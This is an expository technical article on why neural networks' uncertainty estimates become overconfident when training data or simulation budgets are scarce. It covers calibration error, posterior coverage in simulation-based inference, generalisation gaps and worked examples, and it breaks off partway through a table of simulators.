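# Why learned uncertainty estimates become overconfident when training data are scarce, and how conservative training objectives try to correct it

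## What overconfident, calibrated and conservative mean

Many neural networks output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, such as a probability for a diagnosis or a range of plausible values for a physical constant. The network learns this uncertainty from data, like the predictions themselves, and when data are scarce the uncertainty is often too small. A network is overconfident when it reports more certainty than its accuracy justifies. Researchers have designed training objectives that increase the reported uncertainty when data are scarce, and they call a model conservative when its uncertainty estimates err toward being too large.

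*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ecology. The Lotka–Volterra model simulates populations of predators and prey over time, using four parameters that govern how fast each species reproduces and dies. The task is to estimate these parameters from a record of the two populations. Given a record whose true parameters were known, a network trained on few simulations concentrated its probability in a region away from them. A network of the same kind trained on many more simulations spread its probability more widely and placed some of it around the true values. Some error was to be expected with so little data, but the first network was overconfident because the range it gave was too narrow to allow for that error.

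A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a correct 95% range misses the true value one time in twenty. Overconfidence is a property of many predictions taken together, so its definitions all use frequencies.

### Confidence and calibration in a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. For each input it outputs a probability for every category. The category with the highest probability is its prediction $\hat y$, and that highest probability is its confidence $\hat p$. If $y$ is the correct category, the classifier is calibrated when

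$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) illustrates the idea with medical diagnosis. When a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of disease for a group of patients, about 70% of them have it. If only 55% did, the model would be overconfident. A stricter definition applies the same test to the probability of every category, not only the highest.

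No finite dataset can check this equation directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual way round is to sort $N$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and to compare, within each bin $b_m$, the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

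$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_m) - \text{conf}(b_m)\bigr|.$$

In an example with 100 predictions, 60 have an average confidence of 90%, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60%, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0%, or 6%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on a standard set of images in 100 categories, and 4.9% for a much older five-layer network on the same images.

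ECE discards the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident classifier and an overconfident one can have the same score. The direction shows only in the individual bins. The score also depends on where the bin boundaries fall.

### Estimating a simulator's parameters

Most work on conservative training comes from simulation-based inference and concerns a different kind of output, a probability distribution over continuous unknowns. In this field, a simulator is a program that takes parameters $\theta$ and produces data $x$, usually with some randomness. Scientists use the simulator to infer the parameters from data they already have.

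Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the set-up with a thrown ball. The parameter is the angle of the throw and the data are the distance the ball travels. The force is fixed, but a random tailwind and an error in measuring the distance mean that the same angle gives a different distance each time. Before seeing any throw, one has some idea of which angles are plausible, and the prior $p(\theta)$ expresses it as a probability distribution. Once a distance has come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution over angles in the light of that distance:

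$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}.$$

The posterior for a distance of 13 metres has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there but a throw in between cannot.

In a realistic simulator, nobody can compute the likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$, the probability of obtaining the data $x$ from the parameters $\theta$. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) illustrates this with a falling feather. The simulator advances in short time steps, and at each step the feather turns and the air moves at random. The probability of a particular fall time is therefore a sum over every possible sequence of turns and gusts. But running the simulator once is easy, so one draws many parameter values $\theta_i$ from the prior, runs the simulator on each to obtain $x_i$, and trains a network on the resulting pairs. The number of pairs, $N$,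 is the simulation budget.

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a network to output the posterior directly. Given $x$, the network returns a distribution $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. In the simplest version it returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. More often it is a normalising flow, a network that bends a bell curve into a more complicated shape through a series of reversible steps. Training minimises

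$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i),$$

which rewards the network for putting high density on the parameters that really produced each simulation. Deistler and colleagues train on 1,000 simulated throws. After that the network returns a posterior for any new distance at once, with no further simulation.

Neural ratio estimation (NRE) reaches the posterior through a classifier. Half of the training examples are genuine pairs, where $x$ came from running the simulator at $\theta$. In the other half, $\theta$ is a fresh draw from the prior that has nothing to do with $x$. The classifier outputs $d(\theta, x)$, the probability that a pair is genuine. The best possible classifier outputs $p(\theta, x) / [p(\theta, x) + p(\theta)p(x)]$, and a line of algebra then gives

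$$\frac{d(\theta,x)}{1-d(\theta,x)} = \frac{p(\theta,x)}{p(\theta)\,p(x)} = \frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{p(\theta)}.$$

Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. An output of 0.8 means that the observation has made the parameter value four times as probable as before. The formula also links the classifier's calibration to the width of the posterior. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to ratios of 99 and 999, so a classifier that outputs 0.999 when it should output 0.99 inflates the estimated density about tenfold.

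Budgets are small because simulators can be very slow. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that 44,100 simulations of the distribution of matter in the universe took more than 35 million CPU hours, or about 800 hours each, at a relatively low resolution. The simulations belong to a public collection named Quijote, which includes a set of 2,000 meant for machine learning. Bairagi, Wandelt and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?*, tested whether that set is large enough. They trained a network on 1,500 of the simulations to recover five cosmological parameters from the power spectrum, a basic summary of how unevenly matter is spread at each scale. The network fell short of the theoretical limit on precision, and the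 trend suggested that about 4,000 simulations would be enough to come close. They produced 32,768 new simulations to check this forecast, and the results agreed with it. Their study measures precision and does not test for overconfidence, but it shows that 2,000 simulations were too few to approach the limit on one of the easier problems in the field.

### Coverage

A posterior is a whole distribution, and scientists usually condense it into a region that holds most of the probability. For a level $\gamma$, such as 95%, the credible region $\Theta_q(x, \gamma)$ is the smallest set of parameter values to which $q(\theta \mid x)$ gives a total probability of $\gamma$:

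$$\int_{\Theta_q(x,\gamma)} q(\theta \mid x)\,d\theta = \gamma.$$

The region contains all the values whose density exceeds some threshold. It can consist of separate pieces, as it might for the 13-metre throw.

Simulators make such regions easy to test, since every new simulation comes with its true parameters. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, define expected coverage as the probability that the region contains the truth, averaged over parameters and observations, and estimate it by counting over $n$ fresh pairs:

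$$C(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \in \Theta_q(x,\gamma)\}\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\theta_i \in \Theta_q(x_i,\gamma)\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. To check whether the true parameter is inside the region without constructing the region, Laplante and colleagues take 1,000 samples from $q(\theta \mid x_i)$ and compute the density of each. For a 95% region, the threshold is the 5th percentile of these densities, and the true parameter is inside if its density is at least that high.

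The exact posterior passes this test at every level. Each simulated pair comes from drawing $\theta$ from the prior and then $x$ from the simulator. Drawing $x$ first and then $\theta$ from the exact posterior for that $x$ would produce the same distribution of pairs. The parameter is therefore equivalent to a draw from the exact posterior, so it falls in that posterior's 95% region 95% of the time.

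An estimator is overconfident at level $\gamma$ if $C(\gamma) < \gamma$. It is calibrated if $C(\gamma) = \gamma$ at every level, and conservative if $C(\gamma) \ge \gamma$ at every level. A calibrated estimator is therefore also conservative. Hermans and colleagues use the word this way, but Laplante and colleagues reserve it for coverage strictly above the stated level. Delaunoy and colleagues summarize the curve by the area $\int_0^1 (C(\gamma) - \gamma)\,d\gamma$, which is negative for an overconfident estimator and positive for a conservative one. This helps compare methods, but excess coverage at some levels can cancel a shortfall at others.

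If a model reports a standard deviation that is 30% too small, its 95% interval can miss the true parameter more than three times as often as it should. Suppose the centre of the model's estimate differs from the true parameter by a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, but the model reports a standard deviation of 0.7. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.7 ≈ 1.37 on either side of the centre. The error stays within that range about 83% of the time, so the interval misses the true parameter in about 17% of cases instead of 5%.

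Expected coverage is an average, so it guarantees nothing about any single posterior, as Hermans and colleagues point out. Suppose a model's 95% regions contain the truth 90% of the time for half of all observations, and always for the other half. Its expected coverage is exactly 95%, but a scientist with one real observation cannot tell from that figure which half it belongs to.

Scarce data also make calibration harder to test. In a cosmological application, Laplante and colleagues had 1,000 simulations in all and could set aside 100 for testing. With 100 test pairs, an estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a measured coverage of 92% would be compatible with perfect calibration.

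### Why correct coverage is not enough

Imagine a network that ignores its input and returns the prior for every observation. Its 95% region is always the same set, the one that holds 95% of the prior's probability. The true parameters in the test come from the prior, so 95% of them fall in that set. The same holds at any other level:

$$C(\gamma) = P\bigl(\theta \in \Theta_{\text{prior}}(\gamma)\bigr) = \gamma.$$

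The coverage is perfect, even though the network used no training simulations and has learned nothing. The same can happen with a classifier. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it can't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to be ill.

Coverage therefore needs to be paired with a measure of informativeness, meaning how much the estimate narrows down the truth compared with the prior. Hermans and colleagues propose the expected information gain, which is the average increase in the log density of the true parameter from prior to posterior. It is zero for a network that returns the prior.

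The log loss, which is what NPE minimises, is sensitive to informativeness and calibration together. It is the negative logarithm of the density (or, for a classifier, of the probability) that the model gave to what turned out to be true. Averaged over all the pairs the simulator could produce, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(\theta \mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid x)\bigr)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[H\bigl(p(\theta \mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

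The last term is the entropy of the exact posterior, which measures its spread and does not depend on the network. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ lies from the exact posterior. It is zero only when the two coincide, so only the exact posterior minimizes the loss. A network that ignores the data has a higher loss because its estimates are too vague. If a network is overconfident, the loss is large whenever the truth falls where it put little density.

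Laplante and colleagues turn this into a bound on coverage errors. Asking only whether $\theta$ lies inside or outside a region throws information away, and throwing information away cannot increase a KL divergence. Combined with a standard inequality, this gives

$$|C(\gamma) - \gamma| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\text{KL}]}.$$

A network whose expected log loss is close to the best possible must therefore have nearly correct coverage. The reverse is not true, because the prior has correct coverage even though its expected log loss can be far from the best possible.

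Extending the earlier calculation shows how the two measures diverge. Let the exact posterior be a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the prior a bell curve with standard deviation 10. The models in the first three rows of the table all have the right centre and differ only in width. The log loss uses natural logarithms.

| Model's output | 50% interval covers | 95% interval covers | Expected log loss |
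|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7 (too narrow) | 36% | 83% | 1.58 |
| Standard deviation 1 (exact) | 50% | 95% | 1.42 |
| Standard deviation 1.43 (too wide) | 66% | 99.5% | 1.52 |
| The prior, standard deviation 10 | 50% | 95% | 3.72 |

The prior has perfect coverage but by far the worst log loss. Its log loss exceeds the exact posterior's by 2.30, which is the expected information gain. The overconfident model's log loss is close to the best because the model locates the parameter well and errs only in making its widths too small. A model with a low log loss can therefore still have intervals that miss three times as often as they should. Log loss does usefully penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Reporting a width too small by a factor of 1.43 raises the log loss by 0.16, while reporting one too large by the same factor raises it by 0.10.

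In real problems the entropy of the exact posterior is unknown, so the best achievable log loss is also unknown. Comparing log losses shows which of two models is better, but not how far either is from the optimum or whether it is overconfident or conservative. Studies in the field therefore tend to report coverage alongside log loss. All of these statements concern the average over new pairs. The loss on the training pairs can be much lower, and the difference is called the generalisation gap.

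### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even with unlimited simulations, a network should not report certainty. A ball that lands at 13 metres may have been thrown at a low or a high angle, and the distance alone does not determine which. Delaunoy's feather is similarly ambiguous, because gravity and air drag might both be low or both be high given the three measured fall times. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more training data would not reduce it. Measuring more throws or falls might, but that would change the question the network has to answer. The width of the exact posterior is aleatoric uncertainty in this sense.

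Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Delaunoy and colleagues explain that with few simulations, the training data constrain a network's weights only loosely. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but give different posteriors for new observations. More simulations would rule most of them out. Ordinary training selects one setting, and the resulting posterior does not account for the others.

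That omission is enough to produce the 83% coverage calculated above. Suppose the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the network has learned this width perfectly, but because it was trained on few data, the centre it reports is off by a random error with standard deviation 0.71. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, 0.49 + 0.51 = 1, and the true parameter varies around the reported centre with a standard deviation of 1, while the network still reports 0.7. The network is overconfident because the width it reports covers only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and leaves out the epistemic part.

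Errors can also arise when an observation is unlike the training data or when the simulator misdescribes the world, and a larger simulation budget may not fix them. Deistler and colleagues warn that a network trained on throws in light wind can return a spurious posterior for a ball caught by a strong gust. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that when the simulator almost never produces anything like the real observation, few training examples will resemble it, however many simulations one runs.

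## Why fitting few examples produces false certainty

Training selects the weights with the lowest loss on the training examples. Part of that low loss is due to chance, and that part is larger when there are fewer examples. The network's confidence then reflects its errors on the training examples, which are smaller than the errors it will make on new ones.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the probability of heads, and training minimises the log loss over a few tosses of a fair coin. The best-fitting probability is the share of tosses that came up heads. Three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and the fitted model then gives that side a probability of 1. Its training loss is zero, but its loss on the next toss will be infinite half the time.

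### Why the training loss is too low

Let $\hat L_n(\phi)$ be the average loss of the weights $\phi$ on $n$ training examples, and $L(\phi)$ their expected loss on a new example. For weights chosen before seeing the data, the training loss is correct on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat L_n(\phi)] = L(\phi)$. But training chooses the weights after seeing the data. Whatever the dataset, the minimum is at most the loss of any particular weights $\phi'$:

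$$\min_\phi \hat L_n(\phi) \le \hat L_n(\phi').$$

Averaging both sides over datasets gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_\phi \hat L_n(\phi)] \le L(\phi')$. This holds for every $\phi'$, including the best one, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_\phi \hat L_n(\phi)\bigr] \le \min_\phi L(\phi).$$

The weights that training selects cannot do better on new data than the best weights, so on average the best achievable loss lies in the generalisation gap, between the training loss and the loss on new data. Laplante and colleagues use these bounds to explain why neural posterior estimation performs poorly when trained on few simulations.

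The training loss becomes more optimistic as $n$ shrinks. To see why, take $n+1$ examples and leave out each one in turn, which gives $n+1$ smaller datasets. For any weights, the loss on the full dataset is the average of the losses on the smaller ones. Training on the full dataset has to find one set of weights for all of them, while training on each smaller dataset separately can find different weights each time. The separate minima are therefore lower on average:

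$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \hat L^{(-i)}(\phi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \min_\phi \hat L^{(-i)}(\phi),$$

where $\hat L^{(-i)}$ is the loss without example $i$. In expectation, the minimum training loss with $n$ examples is at most the minimum with $n+1$.

For the fair coin, the best achievable log loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The average training loss is 0 after one toss, 0.35 after two, 0.48 after three and 0.64 after ten. When examples greatly outnumber parameters, a correctly specified model with $k$ parameters and $n$ training examples has a training loss about $k/2n$ below the optimum and a loss on new data about $k/2n$ above it, so the generalisation gap is about $k/n$. This approximation from classical statistics fails for a network with more weights than training examples.

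A high loss on new data does not by itself imply overconfidence, since the predictions could simply be poor. The overconfidence comes from the way training sets the confidence. Consider a classifier for two categories that computes a score $s$ for each input and reports $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability that the label $y$ is 1. The last layer of a typical network can multiply all the scores by a common factor. If the training loss is at a minimum, no such factor can reduce it further, and setting the derivative to zero gives

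$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\sigma(s_i) - y_i\bigr)\,s_i = 0.$$

The differences between predicted probabilities and training labels sum to zero when weighted by the scores. In this sense, the scores are the right size for the network's accuracy on the training data. On new data, the scores are often about as large, but the accuracy is lower.

### Higher confidence without higher accuracy

If the network classifies every training example correctly, no finite scores satisfy that equation. Let $m_i > 0$ be the absolute value of the score for example $i$. Multiplying all scores by $\alpha$ changes the training loss to

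$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-\alpha m_i}\bigr),$$

which keeps falling towards zero as $\alpha$ grows. No prediction changes, because every score keeps its sign. The accuracy on new data therefore stays the same, while the confidence tends to 1 on every input with a nonzero score, including the inputs that the network misclassifies. In the limit the network is certain of everything, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on test data equals its test error.

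The table describes a network that correctly classifies all its training examples and 80% of new ones. For simplicity, all its scores have the same absolute value.

| Size of scores | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.53 | 8% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.20 | 19.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 2.00 | 20.0% |

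The training loss falls from each row to the next, while the test loss rises. Scarce data make the problem worse because a network can fit a small dataset perfectly more easily, and because its test error, which the ECE eventually approaches, is higher.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gave this explanation in 2017. In its experiments, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with network depth and width and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though the paper does not claim that these relationships are causal. In one training run, the log loss on test images rose late in training while the share of misclassified images kept falling.

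Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for logistic regression in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. In logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $s = w^\top x$. They assume normally distributed inputs and labels drawn at random from a true logistic model, so even the true model makes mistakes. When the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then lengthens the weight vector without limit while its direction settles. As it does, the expected log loss on new data tends to infinity, and the mean squared distance between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. Stopping at a suitable earlier step avoids both problems.

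The length of the weight vector sets the classifier's confidence, and the appropriate length depends on how accurate the vector's direction is. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) derives this relationship for two equally common categories whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread and different centres. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the learned weights $w$ and the true weights $w^*$, with lengths and angles measured relative to that spread. The error rate depends only on $a = \|w^*\|\cos\theta$, and the classifier is calibrated exactly when $\|w\| = a$.

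Suppose the true weights have length 3. A classifier whose weights point in the right direction misclassifies 7% of inputs. If scarce data lead to a direction with $\cos\theta = 2/3$, then $a = 2$, the error rate rises to 16% and the calibrated length falls to 2. A classifier that keeps the true length of 3 is then overconfident, and its 95% predictions are right only 88% of the time. The weights should therefore be shorter when data are scarce, but unrestricted training makes them longer if the classifier can fit the data perfectly.

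Neural ratio estimation has the same weakness, because it trains a classifier. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) notes that on a finite sample the loss is lowest when the network separates genuine pairs from mismatched ones perfectly, with extreme outputs. Such outputs imply very large posterior densities, so the posterior can be far too narrow.

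### Errors on the training data are too small

A model can be overconfident without fitting its training data perfectly, and linear regression allows an almost exact calculation. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 10 inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The model estimates the 10 coefficients by least squares. It also reports a variance $v$ for its predictions. Apart from a constant, its average log loss over the residuals $r_i$ is

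$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{r_i^2}{2v}\right),$$

and the minimum is at $\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2$, the average squared residual.

This estimate is too small because the coefficients have already adapted to the noise. The noise in the training data is a vector with $n$ independent components. Ten coefficients can match it along 10 directions, which leaves noise in the other $n - 10$:

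$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v] = \frac{n-10}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

With 20 examples the model reports half the true noise variance on average. Errors on new data are larger than the noise, because the error in the coefficients adds to it. For these inputs the average variance of the prediction error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{10}{n-11}\right),$$

which is about $2.11\,\sigma^2$ for 20 examples, more than four times what the model reports. Its 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{0.5}\,\sigma \approx 1.39\,\sigma$ on either side, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of about $1.45\,\sigma$. The interval therefore covers the outcome roughly 66% of the time.

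| Training examples | Average reported variance | Average variance of prediction error | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 σ² | 2.11 σ² | 66% |
| 50 | 0.80 σ² | 1.26 σ² | 88% |
| 100 | 0.90 σ² | 1.11 σ² | 92% |
| 200 | 0.95 σ² | 1.05 σ² | 94% |

These coverages are calculated with both variances fixed at their averages. Letting the variances differ between datasets changes the coverage for 20 examples by only about a percentage point.

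The textbook correction to the reported variance is to divide the sum of squared residuals by $n - 10$ instead of $n$. By the same calculation, this correction raises coverage with 20 examples to about 82%. The rest of the shortfall comes from error in the coefficients.

With 10 examples or fewer, the coefficients can fit every outcome exactly. The residuals are then zero, so the log loss falls without limit as $v$ shrinks. Neural posterior estimation can fail in the same way. If a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation can reproduce every training parameter exactly, it can always lower its training loss by shrinking the standard deviation.

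Learning the ends of an interval directly, without estimating a variance, does not avoid the problem. Quantile regression fits a function that should lie above a stated share $\alpha$ of outcomes, such as 90%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, study it for a linear relation with $d$ inputs and many more than $d$ examples. For $\alpha$ above one half, they prove that the fitted function lies above a share of only about

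$$\alpha - \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n}.$$

With ten training examples per input variable, a bound meant to hold 90% of the time holds about 86% of the time, whatever the distribution of the noise. The fitted function has a constant and a coefficient for each input variable. An error in the constant can make the bound hold more or less often, depending on the noise, but errors in the coefficients always make it hold less often.

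### Overconfidence without excess capacity

In *Don’t Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that logistic regression without any penalty on the weights is overconfident even in its most favourable setting, where the true relation is logistic and the number of examples $n$ far exceeds the number of parameters $d$. Among inputs to which the fitted model gives a probability $p$ above one half, the true frequency is lower than $p$ by about $C_p\,d/n$, where $C_p$ is positive for every such $p$. The proof assumes that inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that $d$ and $n$ grow together at a fixed, small ratio. For classifiers, this result challenges the view, encouraged by the 2017 findings on depth and width, that overconfidence comes from networks large enough to memorise their training data.

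Their formula for the true frequency shows where the excess comes from. If $\hat w$ is the fitted weight vector, $w^*$ the true one and $\theta$ the angle between them, then

$$P(y=1 \mid p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w^*\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat w\|}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w^*\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve. Small errors in many weights add up, and they both lengthen $\hat w$ and turn it away from $w^*$. Either change reduces the fraction in front of $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ below 1, so the model's scores are too large. The term with $Z$ is the part of the true score that the fitted model misses, and averaging over it moves the frequency further towards one half. If $w^*$ has length 1, $\hat w$ is 10% too long and $\cos\theta = 0.9$, then predictions of 90% come true about 85% of the time.

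In simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and more so at smaller ones. The researchers also trained it on 25,000 photographs from five categories. It was overconfident both on the real labels and on artificial labels that they drew from a fitted logistic model to ensure that the relation between inputs and labels was logistic.

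Overconfidence is not inevitable, however. The researchers constructed a replacement for $\sigma$ that makes the fitted model slightly underconfident, though only for probabilities between about 50% and 51%. The theorem also describes the case where the number of inputs, $d$, grows with the sample size, $n$. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ increases, classical theory gives random calibration errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ in either direction, which eventually exceed the bias of order $d/n$. A small model fitted to one large dataset may therefore be underconfident by chance.

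Excess capacity is therefore only one cause of overconfidence. It matters because the bias depends on the ratio $d/n$, so doubling the number of inputs has about the same effect as halving the number of examples.

### One set of weights in place of many

Training keeps only one of the many sets of weights that fit the data, and so leaves out the epistemic uncertainty. To measure what is missing, let $p(\phi \mid D)$ be a distribution that expresses how plausible each set of weights is after seeing the training data $D$. A prediction that takes all of them into account is an average:

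$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\,p(\phi \mid D)\,d\phi.$$

Its variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\bigl[\text{Var}(y \mid x, \phi)\bigr] + \text{Var}_\phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \phi]\bigr).$$

The first part is the aleatoric variance. The second is the epistemic variance, which measures how much the expected outcome varies across plausible weights. In the regression, with no prior preference among coefficients, the omitted epistemic variance averages $1.11\,\sigma^2$ with 20 examples, which is more than the noise variance, and $0.05\,\sigma^2$ with 200.

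Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, prove a theorem about sample size for classifiers, using an example in which two sets of weights give different predictions. The example has only three inputs. The input $v$ has label 1 and its opposite $-v$ has label 0, and each appears about half the time. The third input, $v'$, lies at 45 degrees to $v$ and has label 0, but it appears on average only once in $20n$ examples. A training set of size $n$ therefore has at least a 95% chance of not containing $v'$.

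Without $v'$ in the training set, a weight vector along $v$ classifies all the training examples correctly. So does one that combines a small component along $v$ with a large component at right angles to it. The first gives $v'$ label 1 and the second gives it label 0, both with high confidence if the weight vectors are long. Averaging the two predictions would give about 50%, which is reasonable for an input unlike anything in the training data. Training selects the first weight vector because it separates $v$ from $-v$ more widely for the same length, so the trained model labels $v'$ wrongly.

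The theorem compares this classifier with one trained on a larger sample, whose size is $30n$ in the statement but $50n$ in the proof. For any $\varepsilon$, both classifiers have confidence above $1 - \varepsilon$ on every input if the limit on the length of the weights is large enough. With high probability, the classifier trained on more data is always right, while the other has an accuracy of at most $1 - 1/(20n)$.

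The theorem proves that a smaller sample can reduce accuracy without reducing confidence. It does not show that a smaller sample raises confidence, because it gives the same lower bound on confidence for both classifiers. It also gives little information about the size of the effect, because it concerns a specially constructed distribution and guarantees only a tiny gap in accuracy, which is 0.05 percentage points for $n = 100$.

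The effect was much larger when the same researchers trained a network on photographs in 100 categories after removing about 90% of the training images from half of the categories. The network's average confidence was 73% and its accuracy 40% on the reduced categories, compared with 91% and 84% on the others. Confidence fell where data were scarce, but accuracy fell much further. In another experiment, they assigned random labels to 30% of the training examples, and the network was less confident on clean test images than its accuracy warranted. They attribute this to training that ended before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

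### Calibration on training data and on new data

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measure directly how far calibration on the training data carries over to new data. They start from the inequality

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

and call the last term the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so the substance is in two empirical claims. They claim that networks trained with log loss usually have a training ECE close to zero, even when they still misclassify many training examples. They also claim that the calibration generalisation gap is usually no larger than the difference between test error and training error. If both hold, then approximately

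$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \bigl|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

When a network fits its training data perfectly, the right-hand side equals its test error. The ECE approaches the same value as the scores grow without bound.

Their main experiments use synthetic images of cars and trucks. One network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Early in training, its ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although it still misclassified more than 20% of test images. As training continued, the test error fell but the test ECE rose. By the end, the training error and training ECE were near zero, the test ECE was close to the test error, and most predictions were in the highest confidence bin. A network that received new images throughout training kept a test ECE of at most about 5%.

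The researchers also trained eight networks on between 500 and 10,000 images each. The final expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set rose roughly in proportion to the test error. The bound on the calibration gap held throughout training for several kinds of network, and similar patterns appeared with images from ten categories.

These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Carrell and colleagues recount that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found neural networks reasonably calibrated in 2005, that the 2017 study found newer ones poorly calibrated, and that Minderer and colleagues found the networks of 2021 well calibrated again. If the generalisation gap largely determines calibration, networks from different periods can differ in calibration because their gaps differ. However, Carrell and colleagues state both claims informally, acknowledge exceptions and leave open where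 the claims hold. They trained on small synthetic images without data augmentation, which would have added altered copies of the images. The second claim is also only an upper bound, so ECE can be small even when test error is much higher than training error.

Later work found that whether the training ECE is close to zero depends on when one measures it. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on photographs in ten categories and measured its calibration throughout training. The training ECE started low, rose, and fell again towards the end. With Muon, a training algorithm that evens out the size of weight updates across directions, the training ECE fell almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

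Their explanation uses the margin $m$, which is the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other. For $K$ categories they prove that

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr],$$

where $m$ is the smallest margin within a small distance of each input. If all these margins are positive on the training data, larger scores make them larger and the bound tends to zero. On new data, every misclassified input has a negative margin, and its contribution to the bound grows exponentially with the size of the scores. Since ECE never exceeds 1, the bound soon becomes too loose to predict the test ECE.

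## What experiments show about data scarcity and overconfidence

If networks are overconfident because training uses the same sample to fit and evaluate them, overconfidence should shrink as the sample grows. Hermans and colleagues tested this in simulation-based inference by measuring the coverage of seven methods on seven simulators, using from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Experiments that varied the number of training examples for classifiers gave less uniform results, partly because the amount of training often changed along with the amount of data.

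### Seven methods on seven simulators

The simulators range from a toy problem to two problems in astronomy that take a lot of computation to simulate. The times in the table are for a single processor core.

| Simulator | What the method infers | Data | Time for 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points in a plane | Two parameters of the distribution that generates them | Coordinates of four points | 0.2 seconds |
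| Queue | Three parameters of arrival and service times | Five quantiles of the times between departures | 0.2 seconds |
| Particle collisions | Fermi's constant | Scattering angle | 0.2 seconds |
| Epidemic on a grid | Infection and recovery rates | Snapshot of the grid | 9 seconds |
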